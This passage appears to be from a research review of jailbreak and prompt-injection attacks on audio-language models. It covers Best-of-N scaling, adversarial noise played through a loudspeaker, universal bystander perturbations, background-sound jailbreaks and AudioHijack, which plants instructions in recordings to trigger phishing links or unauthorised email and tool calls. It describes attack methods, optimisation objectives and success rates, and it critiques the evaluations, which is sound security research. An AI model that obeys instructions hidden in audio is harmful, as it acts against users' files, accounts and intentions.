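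A power law is surprising here because the formula for a single request gives a much faster rise. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by variation between requests. Attacks on the easy requests succeed early, leaving a shrinking group of requests with very small chances of success, which slows the rise in the average. The average follows a power law only if enough requests have chances close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against data from the Best-of-N experiments, including some on models that don't accept audio. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law. This fits the explanation, because attacks on every request to it eventually succeeded, so it had no group of very hard requests.

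*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the curve is a power law. In experiments on small open text models, the exponent changed as the number of attempts grew. Biroli also explains the curve by differences between requests, but with fewer extremely hard ones than a power law needs. Failed attacks would then become rarer faster than a fixed exponent predicts, which could explain why some of the 2024 forecasts of attack success were too low. Hughes and colleagues attribute the low forecasts to their method, which treated any request that survived the first 1,000 attempts as unbreakable. Either way, forecasting far beyond the tested number of attempts is risky.

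### Ten open models and 20 attempts

Feng and colleagues' 2026 comparison of jailbreaks gave the attacker a much smaller budget. They tried 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench on the same ten open models that gave unsafe answers to 7.1% of plainly spoken requests.

They tested two forms of Best-of-N. For voice variants, a synthesiser read each request in 20 ways, with random choices of language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. For signal edits, software altered a plain English recording in 20 ways, for example by changing its pitch or adding noise or echo. An attack counted as successful if any of the 20 versions of a request worked. They also tried narrative framing, in which a language model rewrote the request as a role-play and the synthesiser read it once. The table shows the results without any defence.

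| Attack | Versions per request | Attack success rate (%) | Seconds per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6 | 11.9 |
| Signal edits | 20 | 22.3 | 58.5 |
| Voice variants | 20 | 45.8 | 74.8 |

Voice variants had the highest success rate, and a filter on incoming recordings barely lowered it, to 44.1%. Mishearing is a less likely explanation here than it was for the effect of reverberation in Multi-AudioJail, because Feng and colleagues transcribed the recordings with Whisper and remade those with too many errors.

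### Why 20 attempts didn't succeed 77% of the time

If every attempt had an independent 7.1% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 77% of the time (1 − 0.929²⁰). The observed rate for voice variants was 45.8%, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain requests and models. Suppose, for example, that 48% of request-model pairs had a 15% chance of success per attempt and the rest had none. A single attempt would then succeed 7.2% of the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 46.1% of the time, close to the figures in the experiment.

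Differences between the models account for much of the gap. The next table shows the results of applying the same formula to each model separately, using that model's own rate for the plain voice. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Plain voice | Predicted for 20 independent attempts | 20 voice variants | 20 signal edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 99 | 55 | 62 |
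| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 18 | 32 | 3 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 0 | 44 | 3 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 94 | 60 | 37 |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7 | 77 | 59 | 34 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2 | 33 | 53 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Voxtral Mini | 6 | 71 | 53 | 24 |
| Voxtral Small | 19 | 99 | 66 | 40 |
| Average | 7.1 | 51 | 45.8 | 22.3 |

The average prediction falls from 77% to 51%, because extra attempts add little on a model that is already close to 100% and nothing on one that starts at zero. The remaining gap between 51% and 45.8% is an average of large errors in both directions. Six models did better than predicted against the voice variants, and four did worse.

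The signal edits are better evidence that risk is concentrated in particular requests, because they kept the original words, language and speaker. On eight of the ten models, the edits succeeded less often than the formula predicts, and often much less. Many successes probably came from the same requests, while other requests failed under every edit. Some edits may also have made the models more likely to refuse, which would lower the success rate.

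Most of the voice variants changed the language as well as the voice. Of the 2,000 recordings, 1,717 used requests machine-translated into languages other than English. This matters most for Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni, which gave no unsafe answers to the plain voice. With 20 signal edits per request, they gave unsafe answers to only 3 and 1 of the 100 requests, compared with 44 and 24 with 20 voice variants. The number of attempts was the same, so the variants themselves must have been more effective. Language is a likely reason, since both Multi-AudioJail and RedVox found more unsafe answers outside English. But Feng and colleagues don't give separate success rates for language, accent and emotion, so the 45.8% can't be attributed to tone of voice.

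The independence assumption is also artificial. Feng and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable word at every step, which removes nearly all randomness from the answers. Sending an identical recording 20 times should then produce the same answer 20 times and leave the success rate at 7.1%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that a Best-of-N rate is meaningful only if the attempts differ through random changes in the input or in the system under attack. In one of its own tests, the stored answers turned out to be copies of a single attempt. Each was a real answer from the model, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

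### What an attack costs

Narrative framing was the faster attack, taking about 12 seconds per request, against 75 for voice variants and 3 for a plain request. Synthesising the 20 recordings took 43 of the 75 seconds. An attacker could do that in advance, leaving about 31 seconds to query the model and judge the answers. Feng and colleagues measured these times on their own hardware, so a commercial service could be faster or slower.

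The comparison allows one attempt with narrative framing and 20 with voice variants. In 75 seconds, an attacker could try about six framings, and their combined success rate might well exceed 45.8%. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show which attack is stronger given equal time. The ranking also varies by model. Narrative framing succeeded on 86% of requests to Voxtral Small but only 5% of those to Audio Flamingo 3, where signal edits succeeded on 62%.

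Attackers can also combine methods. Hughes and colleagues began each request with a spoken introduction designed to weaken refusals, then applied the random changes. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 31 attempts with the introduction succeeded as often as 6,000 without it. The 31 attempts don't include the separate automated search that found the introduction, but an attacker needs to run that search only once because the same introduction works for many requests.

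### Reporting one attempt or many

Although a success rate for one attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker, a rate for many attempts overstates the risk from someone who asks once and gives up, or from a bystander who has a single recording and can't hear the reply and try again. The 2024 experiments and the 2026 comparison both assume a user who can submit audio files, read each answer and continue.

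How many attempts such a user can make depends partly on rate limits, which cap the number of requests a service accepts in a given time. At three seconds each, 20 attempts take a minute and 7,200 take six hours. If a service allowed 100 spoken requests a day, 7,200 attempts on one harmful request would take 72 days from a single account. Because of rate limits, Hughes and colleagues got GPT-4o results for only 74 of their 159 requests when they tested edits one at a time. But a limit high enough for ordinary users may still allow the early attempts, which can produce many of the successes. In the team's attacks with typed requests on Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the successes at 10,000 attempts came within the first 100.

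Researchers can report the whole range if they keep the result of every attempt. Suppose they made *M* attempts on a request and *k* succeeded. The chance that a random selection of *N* of those attempts contains at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* attempts from *M*. If 2 of 20 attempts succeeded, an attacker limited to 5 of them would succeed 45% of the time. Averaging this probability over all requests gives the attack success rate for five attempts without new queries.

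Estimating the success rate for more attempts than the researchers made requires an assumption about how much requests differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1, to the results of a few attempts on each request. The curve allows for some requests being easier than others. Applying the average rate to all of them would give the same kind of overestimate as the 77% figure.

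More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakenly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would wrongly count 18% of requests as broken after 20 harmless answers to each. Feng and colleagues found good agreement between their judge and human readers, but they checked only 20 answers for each combination of attack and defence, too few to measure an error rate of 1%. Hughes and colleagues removed false alarms by hand, which could make their attack success rates too low because the program had already stopped trying on those requests.

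*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the evaluation procedure could move the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. It recommends publishing the individual attempts and the failure rates for different numbers of attempts. It does not settle whether the extra successes from repeated sampling reveal harmful behaviour the model usually suppresses, or whether some are incoherent answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

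## Adversarial noise played in a room

A bystander with a loudspeaker may get only one chance to attack somebody else's phone. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could control an audio-language model with a computed noise (*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, 2026). They attacked one model, Qwen2-Audio, whose weights are public, and had white-box access to it.

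### Two attacks, first tested as files

The first attack tries to make the model produce a chosen sentence when nobody has spoken. The team computed noises for three sentences: a wake phrase, the same phrase with an order to delete calendar entries, and the phrase with an order to send money. The noises lasted two or four seconds, and their peaks reached 1% or 10% of the largest value an audio file can hold. The team fed them to the model as files. For each of the 12 combinations of sentence, length and loudness, the model produced the exact sentence in all ten attempts.

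However, Qwen2-Audio only wrote the command as text and could not edit a calendar or send money. The text would do harm only if another program treated it as the user's request, which could happen if the model served as the speech recogniser inside an assistant. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the separate wake-phrase detectors and password checks that real assistants may have.

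The second attack spoils a conversation. An innocent user speaks while the noise plays, and the model mishears. There is no target sentence, so the team looked for a noise δ that pushed the encoder's vectors as far as possible from those for the clean speech *x*:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ over δ, subject to peak(δ) ≤ ε

E is the audio encoder. Leaving the language model out of the calculation makes it much faster. The team optimised on 100 four-second clips of people reading aloud, tested on 2,000 clips, and compared the results with those from random noise of similar magnitude. Both columns are percentages.

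| Added noise | Word error rate | Unusually uncertain transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 1% peak | 21 | 5.65 |
| Computed, 1% peak | 28 | 15.45 |
| Random, 10% peak | 21 | 17.15 |
| Computed, 10% peak | 55 | 62.75 |

The last column, which the paper treats as an attack success rate, is the share of clips whose transcripts had higher perplexity than 99% of transcripts of clean speech. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is of its own words. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain, and 4 means it was as unsure as if it had to pick among four equally likely options at every step. Random noise alone pushed perplexity above the 99% threshold for about 17% of clips at the louder setting, so only the other 46 percentage points are evidence of an adversarial effect.

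Even that comparison may make the computed noise look more effective than it is. If the team matched only the peaks of the two noises, the computed one could have had up to three times the power of the random one, because most samples of uniform random noise are well below the peak. The word error rates also need care because they compare each transcript with the model's own transcript of the clean clip. In one published example, the model put a label before the clean transcript but omitted it when random noise was present. It misheard nothing, but the missing label counts as a word error. This may partly explain why random noise produced the same 21% word error rate at both levels.

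### Why a room ruins a computed noise

White-box optimisation adjusts every sample of a noise to suit the model, and a room changes them all. Ignoring distortion inside the devices, the phone receives roughly

received(t) = (h ∗ δ)(t − d) + everything else in the room

Here *d* is a delay, *h* is the combined response of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, and ∗ is the operation Multi-AudioJail used to add reverberation to speech.

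The attacker knows neither *d* nor *h*. At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels about 2 centimetres between samples, so moving the phone that far shifts the noise by one sample. The encoder also cuts its input into frames, and the attacker can't know where in the noise the first cut will fall.

Echoes blur the noise and also change how strong each frequency is. At 4,000 Hz, a reflection that travels 4.3 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives with its peaks on the direct sound's troughs, so the two partly cancel. Other frequencies grow stronger at the same spot. A small laptop speaker barely reproduces low notes, the phone's microphone picks up some frequencies better than others, and the user's voice or a fan mixes with the noise.

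### Averaging over simulated distortions

An attacker can prepare for these changes by simulating many of them during optimisation:

minimise the average of L( f(A(δ)), y ) over random distortions A, subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

This is the usual objective for a perturbation, except that the model receives a distorted noise A(δ) instead of δ. At each step, the program randomly distorts several copies of the noise, calculates which direction of change would improve each copy, and changes the noise in the average direction. Details that work under most distortions accumulate, while a detail that works only at one alignment tends to average out because it helps a few copies and hurts others. This method, often called expectation over transformation, leaves the attacker fewer noises to choose from, so the attacker may need a louder one.

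Sadasivan and colleagues simulated three distortions by shifting the adversarial noise in time, adding random noise, and removing random bands of frequencies. They then played the result through the speaker of an HP Chromebook, recorded it on an iPhone 15, and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio.

| Distortions simulated during optimisation | Success after playback (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| Time shifts | 0 |
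| Time shifts and random noise | 0 |
| Time shifts and missing frequencies | 70 |
| All three | 100 |

Noise prepared without simulated distortions lost all its effect when played through a loudspeaker instead of fed in as a file, while noise prepared with all three worked as well as it did from the file. Simulating missing frequencies helped most, which suggests that this laptop and phone did more damage by altering frequencies than by shifting the noise in time. The team did not simulate missing frequencies without time shifts, so the table doesn't show whether that would have been enough.

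Each percentage is the share of successes among ten answers generated with different random seeds, apparently from the same recording, so 100% doesn't mean the attack worked in ten rooms or even on ten playbacks. The scoring was more lenient than for files, because the target sentence only had to appear somewhere in the answer. The paper doesn't give the distance or the sound level in the room. Since none of the simulated distortions was an echo, the attack may depend on the phone being close to the laptop, where the direct sound is much louder than its reflections. All the room tests used the louder setting. The paper calls the noises stealthy but reports no listening test.

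For the second attack, the team played 25 clips of speech together with the noise and generated four transcripts of each. Average perplexity was about 1 for speech alone, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with computed noise, though the results varied widely between transcripts. Computed noise did more harm than random noise in the room too, but the paper gives no word error rate for this test, so the number of words a user would lose is unknown.

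### Transfer and simple countermeasures

To test transfer, Sadasivan and colleagues replaced Qwen2-Audio's standard written instructions with ones that told it to ignore background noise. The wake phrase still appeared in every answer, and average perplexity under the second attack fell only from 14.1 to 12.0. A written instruction is therefore a poor defence against this attack. The test did not include a second model, so we don't know whether the same noise would affect a product with a different encoder.

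Processing the sound before it reaches the model worked better. The next table shows how often the noise for the wake phrase still succeeded, in per cent.

| Processing | Original file | Recording made in the room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Sample rate raised or lowered by 20% | 100 | 0 |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100 | 100 |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70 | 0 |
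| Compression with EnCodec | 0 to 50 | 0 |

EnCodec is a neural network that compresses audio and reconstructs it. It stopped the attack in the room recording at all five compression levels, and in the original file at all but the lightest. In this test, noise that had already been through a loudspeaker and a microphone could withstand little further change.

None of the attackers in the table knew about the processing. An attacker who did could add it to the simulated distortions. For example, Sadasivan and colleagues found that time shifts stopped only noises that had been optimised without them. They expect that attackers could also adapt to EnCodec, but they did not test this.

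### Adding a sound after the user has spoken

A bystander may want to replace the user's request instead of garbling it. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for someone who doesn't know what the user will say or how long they will speak. The attacker waits for the user to finish and then plays a prepared sound, which doesn't need to line up with the user's words. The assistant must still be listening, so one that stops recording promptly leaves less time for the attack.

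The team optimised a single sound over a collection of ordinary requests so that it would work after many different ones. They also averaged over recorded room responses so that the sound would still work despite echoes. To hide its purpose from people nearby, they sped up spoken instructions or used music, sound effects or harmless speech as the starting sound.

This attack is closer to audio prompt injection than to a jailbreak, because the instruction comes from a bystander rather than the user, though Chen and colleagues call it a jailbreak with a "weak adversary". They also tested a user who controls the whole recording. On ten end-to-end models, a universal perturbation succeeded at least 87% of the time for that user and at least 76% for the bystander. Over the air, the rates were 88% for the user and 70% for the bystander.

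Sounds made on open models also transferred to GPT-4o-Audio, where the bystander's version succeeded 13% to 34% of the time. The version in which the attacker controlled everything largely failed. These results are stronger evidence about commercial systems than Sadasivan and colleagues offer, though the model is now old.

Known written jailbreaks work less well when spoken, which gives attackers a reason to compute a sound instead. Chen and colleagues found that such jailbreaks succeeded 42.7% of the time on text models but only 9.1% of the time on end-to-end audio models after conversion to speech.

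Other published success rates for the attack are much lower. *Acoustic Interference* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.71% on Qwen2-Audio and 20.41% on LLaMA-Omni, another open model. Its comparison combines figures from papers with different conditions and judges, so the low rates may come from sounds computed for some other model. If so, they show how much less often the attack succeeds without white-box access to its target.

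### Natural background sounds and harmless sentences

*ERIS* (Zhang and Lin, 2025) describes an attack that uses natural background sounds. *Acoustic Interference* describes a separate attack and, despite its title, is not about background noise. In both attacks, the attacker is the user and the sound reaches the model as a file.

Zhang and Lin searched for effective mixtures of everyday sounds, such as rain, birdsong, drums and laughter, instead of computing a wave sample by sample. Their program began by mixing a spoken harmful request with sounds from a library of 33 types. GPT-4o scored the target model's answers for harmfulness, and the program blended the higher-scoring recordings with each other, sometimes adding a new sound. It repeated this until an answer got the top score or the search ended.

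On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, the attack success rate was 91% on Qwen2-Audio, 94% on DiVA, 95% on MiniCPM-o-2.6 and 100% on the older Qwen-Audio. Best-of-N averaged 51% on the same four models. The paper doesn't state how many attempts either attack made, so the gap could reflect more attempts as well as a better search. It also lacks the most useful control, an equal number of random mixtures, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed and how much came from trying many noisy versions of each request.

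Zhang and Lin argue that people would hear natural speech in an ordinary setting, but they report no listening test. The harmful request is still spoken aloud, so the background sound wouldn't hide it from a person in the room.

Wang and colleagues paired a harmful request, written as a jailbreak, with a clip of a harmless spoken sentence. They generated thousands of synthetic voices, kept a varied selection and ranked them by how well they had helped written jailbreaks on one open model. Against a new model, the attacker first tries the text alone. If that fails, the attacker adds up to 30 of the best clips, one at a time.

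The attack success rate rose on all ten models in the study. On Gemini 3 Pro, it went from 34.5% for text alone to 93.1%. A control used ordinary synthetic voices instead of the selected ones. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was 51.0% for text alone, 85.2% with ordinary voices and 100% with the selected voices. On GPT-4o-Audio, the corresponding rates were 56.1%, 71.1% and 75.6%. About two thirds to three quarters of the rise on these two models therefore came from adding any spoken clip, or from the extra attempts that the clips allowed.

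RedVox similarly found that even a silent clip made several open models less likely to refuse a written request. But the wording of the request still mattered a great deal. With less effective written requests, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4o-Audio's rate only from zero to 1.1%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the clips made the strongest written jailbreaks less successful.

### Noise computed while someone is speaking

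A universal perturbation is the same whatever the user says. One computed for a particular sentence can do more damage, but the attacker normally needs the whole sentence to compute it, and by then it is too late to interfere. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to avoid this problem by predicting the speaker's next words.

The attack program transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and a language model predicts how the sentence will continue. A second neural network uses both the sound and the text to produce three seconds of noise. This network was trained in advance against the target, Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser that preceded current audio-language models. The signal-to-noise ratio was 20 dB.

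At its most effective, the attack raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%. White noise at the same level changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so nearly all of the increase came from the noise's adversarial design. This separates the adversarial effect from the effect of ordinary noise more clearly than the tests on Qwen2-Audio did, partly because Xie and colleagues matched the two noises by power.

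But the 35.6% figure is for noise that starts the instant the program stops listening. In practice, the program took 0.6 seconds on average to compute the noise. The table shows the word error rate (%) for different delays, averaged over the four listening times.

| Delay (seconds) | Sound and predicted text | Sound only | Universal perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27.9 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
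| 0.5 | 19.2 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| 1.0 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 |

With a realistic delay, the text added only two or three points. The benefit also doesn't seem to come from correct predictions. Xie and colleagues trained another version on the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words, and it did worse than the version with guesses in nine of 12 comparisons. The text may have helped the network learn in some way that has little to do with predicting speech.

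The noise also transferred poorly to other speech recognisers. It raised the word error rate to as much as 19% on HuBERT, which has a similar design. On a small version of Whisper, the rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Qwen2-Audio and many other audio-language models use Whisper's encoder, so this attack poses little threat to them in its present form. Xie and colleagues did not play the noise over the air, where echoes that the network never trained on could also weaken it.

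### How much harm does ordinary noise do?

Ordinary noise from crowds and traffic also causes mistakes, so a test of adversarial noise has to show that it has a greater effect. The random hiss used in the controls above is a weak substitute for ordinary noise, because real rooms contain voices, music and sudden bangs.

In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mixed everyday sounds into speech and tested 11 models, including Qwen2-Audio. The sounds came from four settings, and they used one to four at once. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Qwen2-Audio and the newer Qwen3-Omni with three sounds.

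| Background | Word error rate, Qwen2-Audio | Spoken arithmetic correct, Qwen2-Audio | Spoken arithmetic correct, Qwen3-Omni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5 | 66 | 91 |
| Classroom | 10.0 | 33 | 72 |
| Farm animals | 14.5 | 20 | 44 |
| Storm | 24.6 | 15 | 29 |
| Outdoors | 36.0 | 6 | 18 |

The classroom sounds included coughing and typing. The outdoor sounds included children playing. Zhang and colleagues think these did the most damage because they resemble the speech the model has to process. That is plausible, but the outdoor setting also had birds, footsteps and a stream.

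The paper is unclear about how loud the sounds were. One step scales each sound to the same power as the speech, so three played together would be almost 5 dB louder than the speech. The paper then describes a fixed setting that would leave the sounds at their original level. If the first description is right, the conditions were harsh, and many people would also struggle to understand the speech.

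Still, unaltered everyday sounds, if they are loud enough, can take Qwen2-Audio more than halfway to the 55% word error rate it had under computed noise. The first attack by Sadasivan and colleagues is stronger evidence of a distinct adversarial threat, because random background noise would almost never make a model write a chosen sentence about sending money.

Filtering out noise can increase speech recognition errors. With one classroom sound, Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 4.2% to 12.9% after Zhang and colleagues cleaned the recording with the noisereduce package. Sadasivan and colleagues used the same package, possibly with different settings, in their countermeasure tests. A filter that blocks an attack is of limited use if it triples the errors in ordinary speech.

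Commercial voice agents handled noise better in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a test in which simulated customers phoned a shop to return or change orders. A program checked whether the agent had left the shop's database in the right state. The agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed an average of 55% of tasks with clean audio and 51% with background noise, including chatter, traffic, ringing phones and barking dogs.

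The noisy condition also muffled the voice at times and dropped short pieces of audio, so noise alone may have lowered completion by less than 4 points. Each agent's completion rate fell by 2 to 4 points on 114 tasks, a difference of at most about five tasks, which could be chance. Changing the accent had a larger average effect, reducing completion to 44%, though the accents were synthetic and most of the drop came from xAI's agent.

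An average of 4 points can still include serious mistakes. Ray and colleagues examined tasks that most agents completed with clean audio but not under realistic conditions, which combined noise, accents and interruptions. Transcription errors accounted for 16 of 48 failures, and agents often got stuck on a customer's name or email address even when the customer spelled it out. An attacker who wanted to keep people out of their accounts might need to disrupt only the few seconds when they give those details.

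Neither test measured refusals. In Jailbreak-AudioBench, machine noise made SALMONN 13B give more harmful answers, so a noisy room may make some models less safe even if no attacker has computed adversarial noise.

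## AudioHijack and instructions hidden in ordinary recordings

People often give an assistant a recording that someone else made, such as an interview to summarise or a song to identify. Anyone who can alter the recording beforehand can try to hide an instruction in it. Chen and colleagues, whose account of audio prompt injection appeared in the first section, presented their version of this attack, AudioHijack, at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. (AUDIOJAILBREAK, whose first author is also named Chen, is by a different team.) The attacker in AudioHijack has white-box access to the model or a closely related one.

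### Planting the instruction in the model's own reply

AudioHijack builds on a proof of concept by Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They first tried mixing a spoken instruction into a recording, but this didn't work on PandaGPT, an early open model that accepts sound. They also considered changing a recording until its internal vector matched that of a written instruction. One difficulty was that PandaGPT's encoder compresses a whole recording into one vector, the space its language model uses for a single piece of a word.

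The successful attack used a perturbation that made the model write the attacker's instruction in its first reply. A chat model receives the earlier conversation again with every new question, so that instruction keeps influencing its later answers. In one example, PandaGPT produced a phishing message when the user asked it to describe a sound. In another, it kept mentioning Italy.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed individual examples and reported no success rate. They put no limit on the size of the perturbation and didn't try to hide it from listeners. They computed it for a predictable request to describe the sound.

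### Three obstacles

AudioHijack also plants a sentence in the model's reply, but it has to work on a wider range of models and with questions the attacker can't predict.

The first obstacle is discrete audio tokens. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the attacker can't calculate which changes would help. Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing choice of one entry with a weighted mixture of every entry. Leaving out a random term, the weights have this form:

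weight of entry *k* = exp(−*d*ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−*d*ⱼ/τ)

Here *d*ₖ is the distance from the sound vector to entry *k*, and τ controls how evenly the weight spreads. If there are two entries at distances 1 and 2, and τ is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If a small change to the sound moves the distances to 1.1 and 1.9, the weights become 0.69 and 0.31. The nearest entry is the same, but the attacker can see from the weights that the change moved the vector towards the other one. The attack program uses these smooth weights only to decide how to alter the recording. When it computes the model's reply, it uses the nearest entry, as the model does.

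The second obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know what the user will request. Chen and colleagues found that when an attack failed on a new request, the model was giving more attention to the request than to the altered recording. Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The team therefore optimised each recording over many different requests and added a penalty whenever the model's attention to the recording fell below a minimum.

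The third obstacle is that a listener may notice the change. Most earlier attacks added a separate faint noise to the recording, which can be heard as a hiss in the pauses. AudioHijack instead cuts the recording into short pieces and passes each one through its own filter, using the same operation that adds reverberation to speech. The filters start as the measured echo of a real room, and the program adjusts them to control the model while keeping them close to that echo. Because the change consists of copies of the recording's own sound, it is usually quiet where the recording is quiet.

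Write *x* for the original recording, *x′* for the altered one, *r* for a user's request and *y* for the planted reply. The program then minimises

average of L( f(*x′*, *r*), *y* ) over requests *r* + α × (distance of *x′* from *x* with natural echo) + β × (shortfall in attention to *x′*)

The constants α and β set the importance of sounding natural and of holding the model's attention.

Chen and colleagues tested the second idea separately on Voxtral Mini. Recordings optimised for a single request produced the intended behaviour on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour. Recordings optimised for many requests always did so on more than 77%. The attention penalty added 1 to 14 points, so varied training requests seem to matter more than the penalty.

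### Results on 13 open models

The team tried to make the models misbehave in six ways: claim that they couldn't hear the audio, refuse an ordinary request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona or misuse a tool. For the five that don't involve tools, they chose ten target replies and tested each on all 13 models with 100 new requests. They used three judge models to decide whether the model had behaved as the attacker intended.

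The 13,000 trials used only about 130 altered recordings, each tested with 100 requests. They are therefore good evidence that an altered recording works with many requests, but weaker evidence that the attack works on many kinds of recording.

The average attack success rate across the models was between 84% and 94% for each of these five kinds. The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% is wider because it includes tool misuse, which the team tested on only three models. Both ends of that range come from those three models.

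SpeechGPT was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 for each of the other two models that use only discrete tokens. With fewer tokens, a subtle change to the sound has fewer ways to alter what the language model receives. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, and the team didn't test one model with codebooks of different sizes. SpeechGPT also did badly in JALMBench, where Peng and colleagues thought it understood audio poorly. Shrinking a codebook to block the attack might also make a model worse at understanding audio.

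Some successful attacks would do little harm. For example, a user who hears that the assistant can't process a recording may try again. VITA-Audio and LLaMA-Omni sometimes corrected the planted falsehood later in their replies, which slightly lowered the attacks' success rates against them.

Most of the tests used 15-second recordings, much shorter than a typical meeting or podcast. On Gemma 3n, the smallest model, the team also altered 15 seconds within longer recordings to make the model reply that it couldn't hear. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised it to 89%. Preparing each recording took about half an hour to two hours on two graphics processors. The attacker could then use it on any number of people.

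### Searches, downloads and emails

Chen and colleagues gave Ultravox, Phi-4-multimodal and Voxtral Mini four tools: web search, file download, a calendar and email. An attempt succeeded only if the model called the right tool, in a valid format, with the details the attacker wanted. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the planted instruction was in ordinary language.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox | Phi-4-multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
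| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run a web search | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Download a file | 86 | 78 | 89 |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95 | 83 | 59 |

Voxtral Mini did best on the last task because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The attack still influenced the model, but the user had a chance to stop the email.

The models were more vulnerable when the planted text was already formatted as a tool call, with average attack success on file downloads rising from 84% to 93%. Chen and colleagues suggest that training has made models too likely to produce this format. Software that runs anything resembling a tool call in a model's reply would make the problem worse, because the attack controls the reply.

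### Microsoft, Mistral and closed models

The team then sent altered recordings through programming interfaces to three commercial models: Phi-4-multimodal on Microsoft Azure, and Mistral's Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small. They had prepared the recordings on the open versions of Phi-4-multimodal and Voxtral Mini. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
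| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims it can't hear | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses an ordinary request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

These rates may be too high, because the team used only trials that had already succeeded on the open model, 50 of each kind. An attacker can also test a recording before releasing it, but can't choose the victim's question.

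The first two columns show what happens when a company sells access to a model whose weights, or those of a close relative, are public, so they reveal little about closed models. Voxtral Small is a better test of transfer because the attackers computed nothing on it, though it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini. Its average across the six kinds was 45%, compared with 72% for Voxtral Mini. Chen and colleagues report no tests on GPT, Gemini or Claude, and they acknowledge that transfer between model families remains poor. The results therefore don't show that AudioHijack threatens those products, but they do show that keeping the language model private doesn't protect a system that reuses a public audio encoder.

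The team reported the problem to Microsoft and Mistral before publication, according to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. Mistral didn't reply to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. In a statement to the magazine, reproduced by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers but described the study as testing "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers usually build models into applications and can use Microsoft's tools to add further protection.

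Microsoft is right about the limits of the test. The researchers defined the tools themselves, and no one's files or calendars were lost. An application that asked for confirmation before every email would have blocked some of the attacks, as Voxtral Mini's own questions did. But Microsoft's reply leaves protection to each developer, and the model itself would provide little if a developer connected it directly to an email account.

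### Would a listener notice?

Chen and colleagues base their claim that the altered recordings are imperceptible on software that compares sounds. They didn't ask anyone to listen to the recordings, and they write in their ethics statement that no human subjects took part in any of the experiments.

The signal-to-noise ratio was about 29 dB for speech, which would normally mean that the change had roughly one eight-hundredth of the power of the recording. But the team compared the altered speech with a copy of the original with natural echo added, so the 29 dB leaves out the echo, which may be the most noticeable part of the change. The team reports that AudioHijack improved on the better of the older attacks that add noise by 2.9 to 7.1 dB, but they compared those attacks with the original recording, so the figures don't measure the same thing.

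Even compared with the echoing copy, the speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a measure of perceived quality whose maximum is about 4.5. That was well above the better noise attack's 2.23, but people might still hear differences. The speech scored 0.92 out of 1 for estimated intelligibility, which shows only that the words should be easy to understand.

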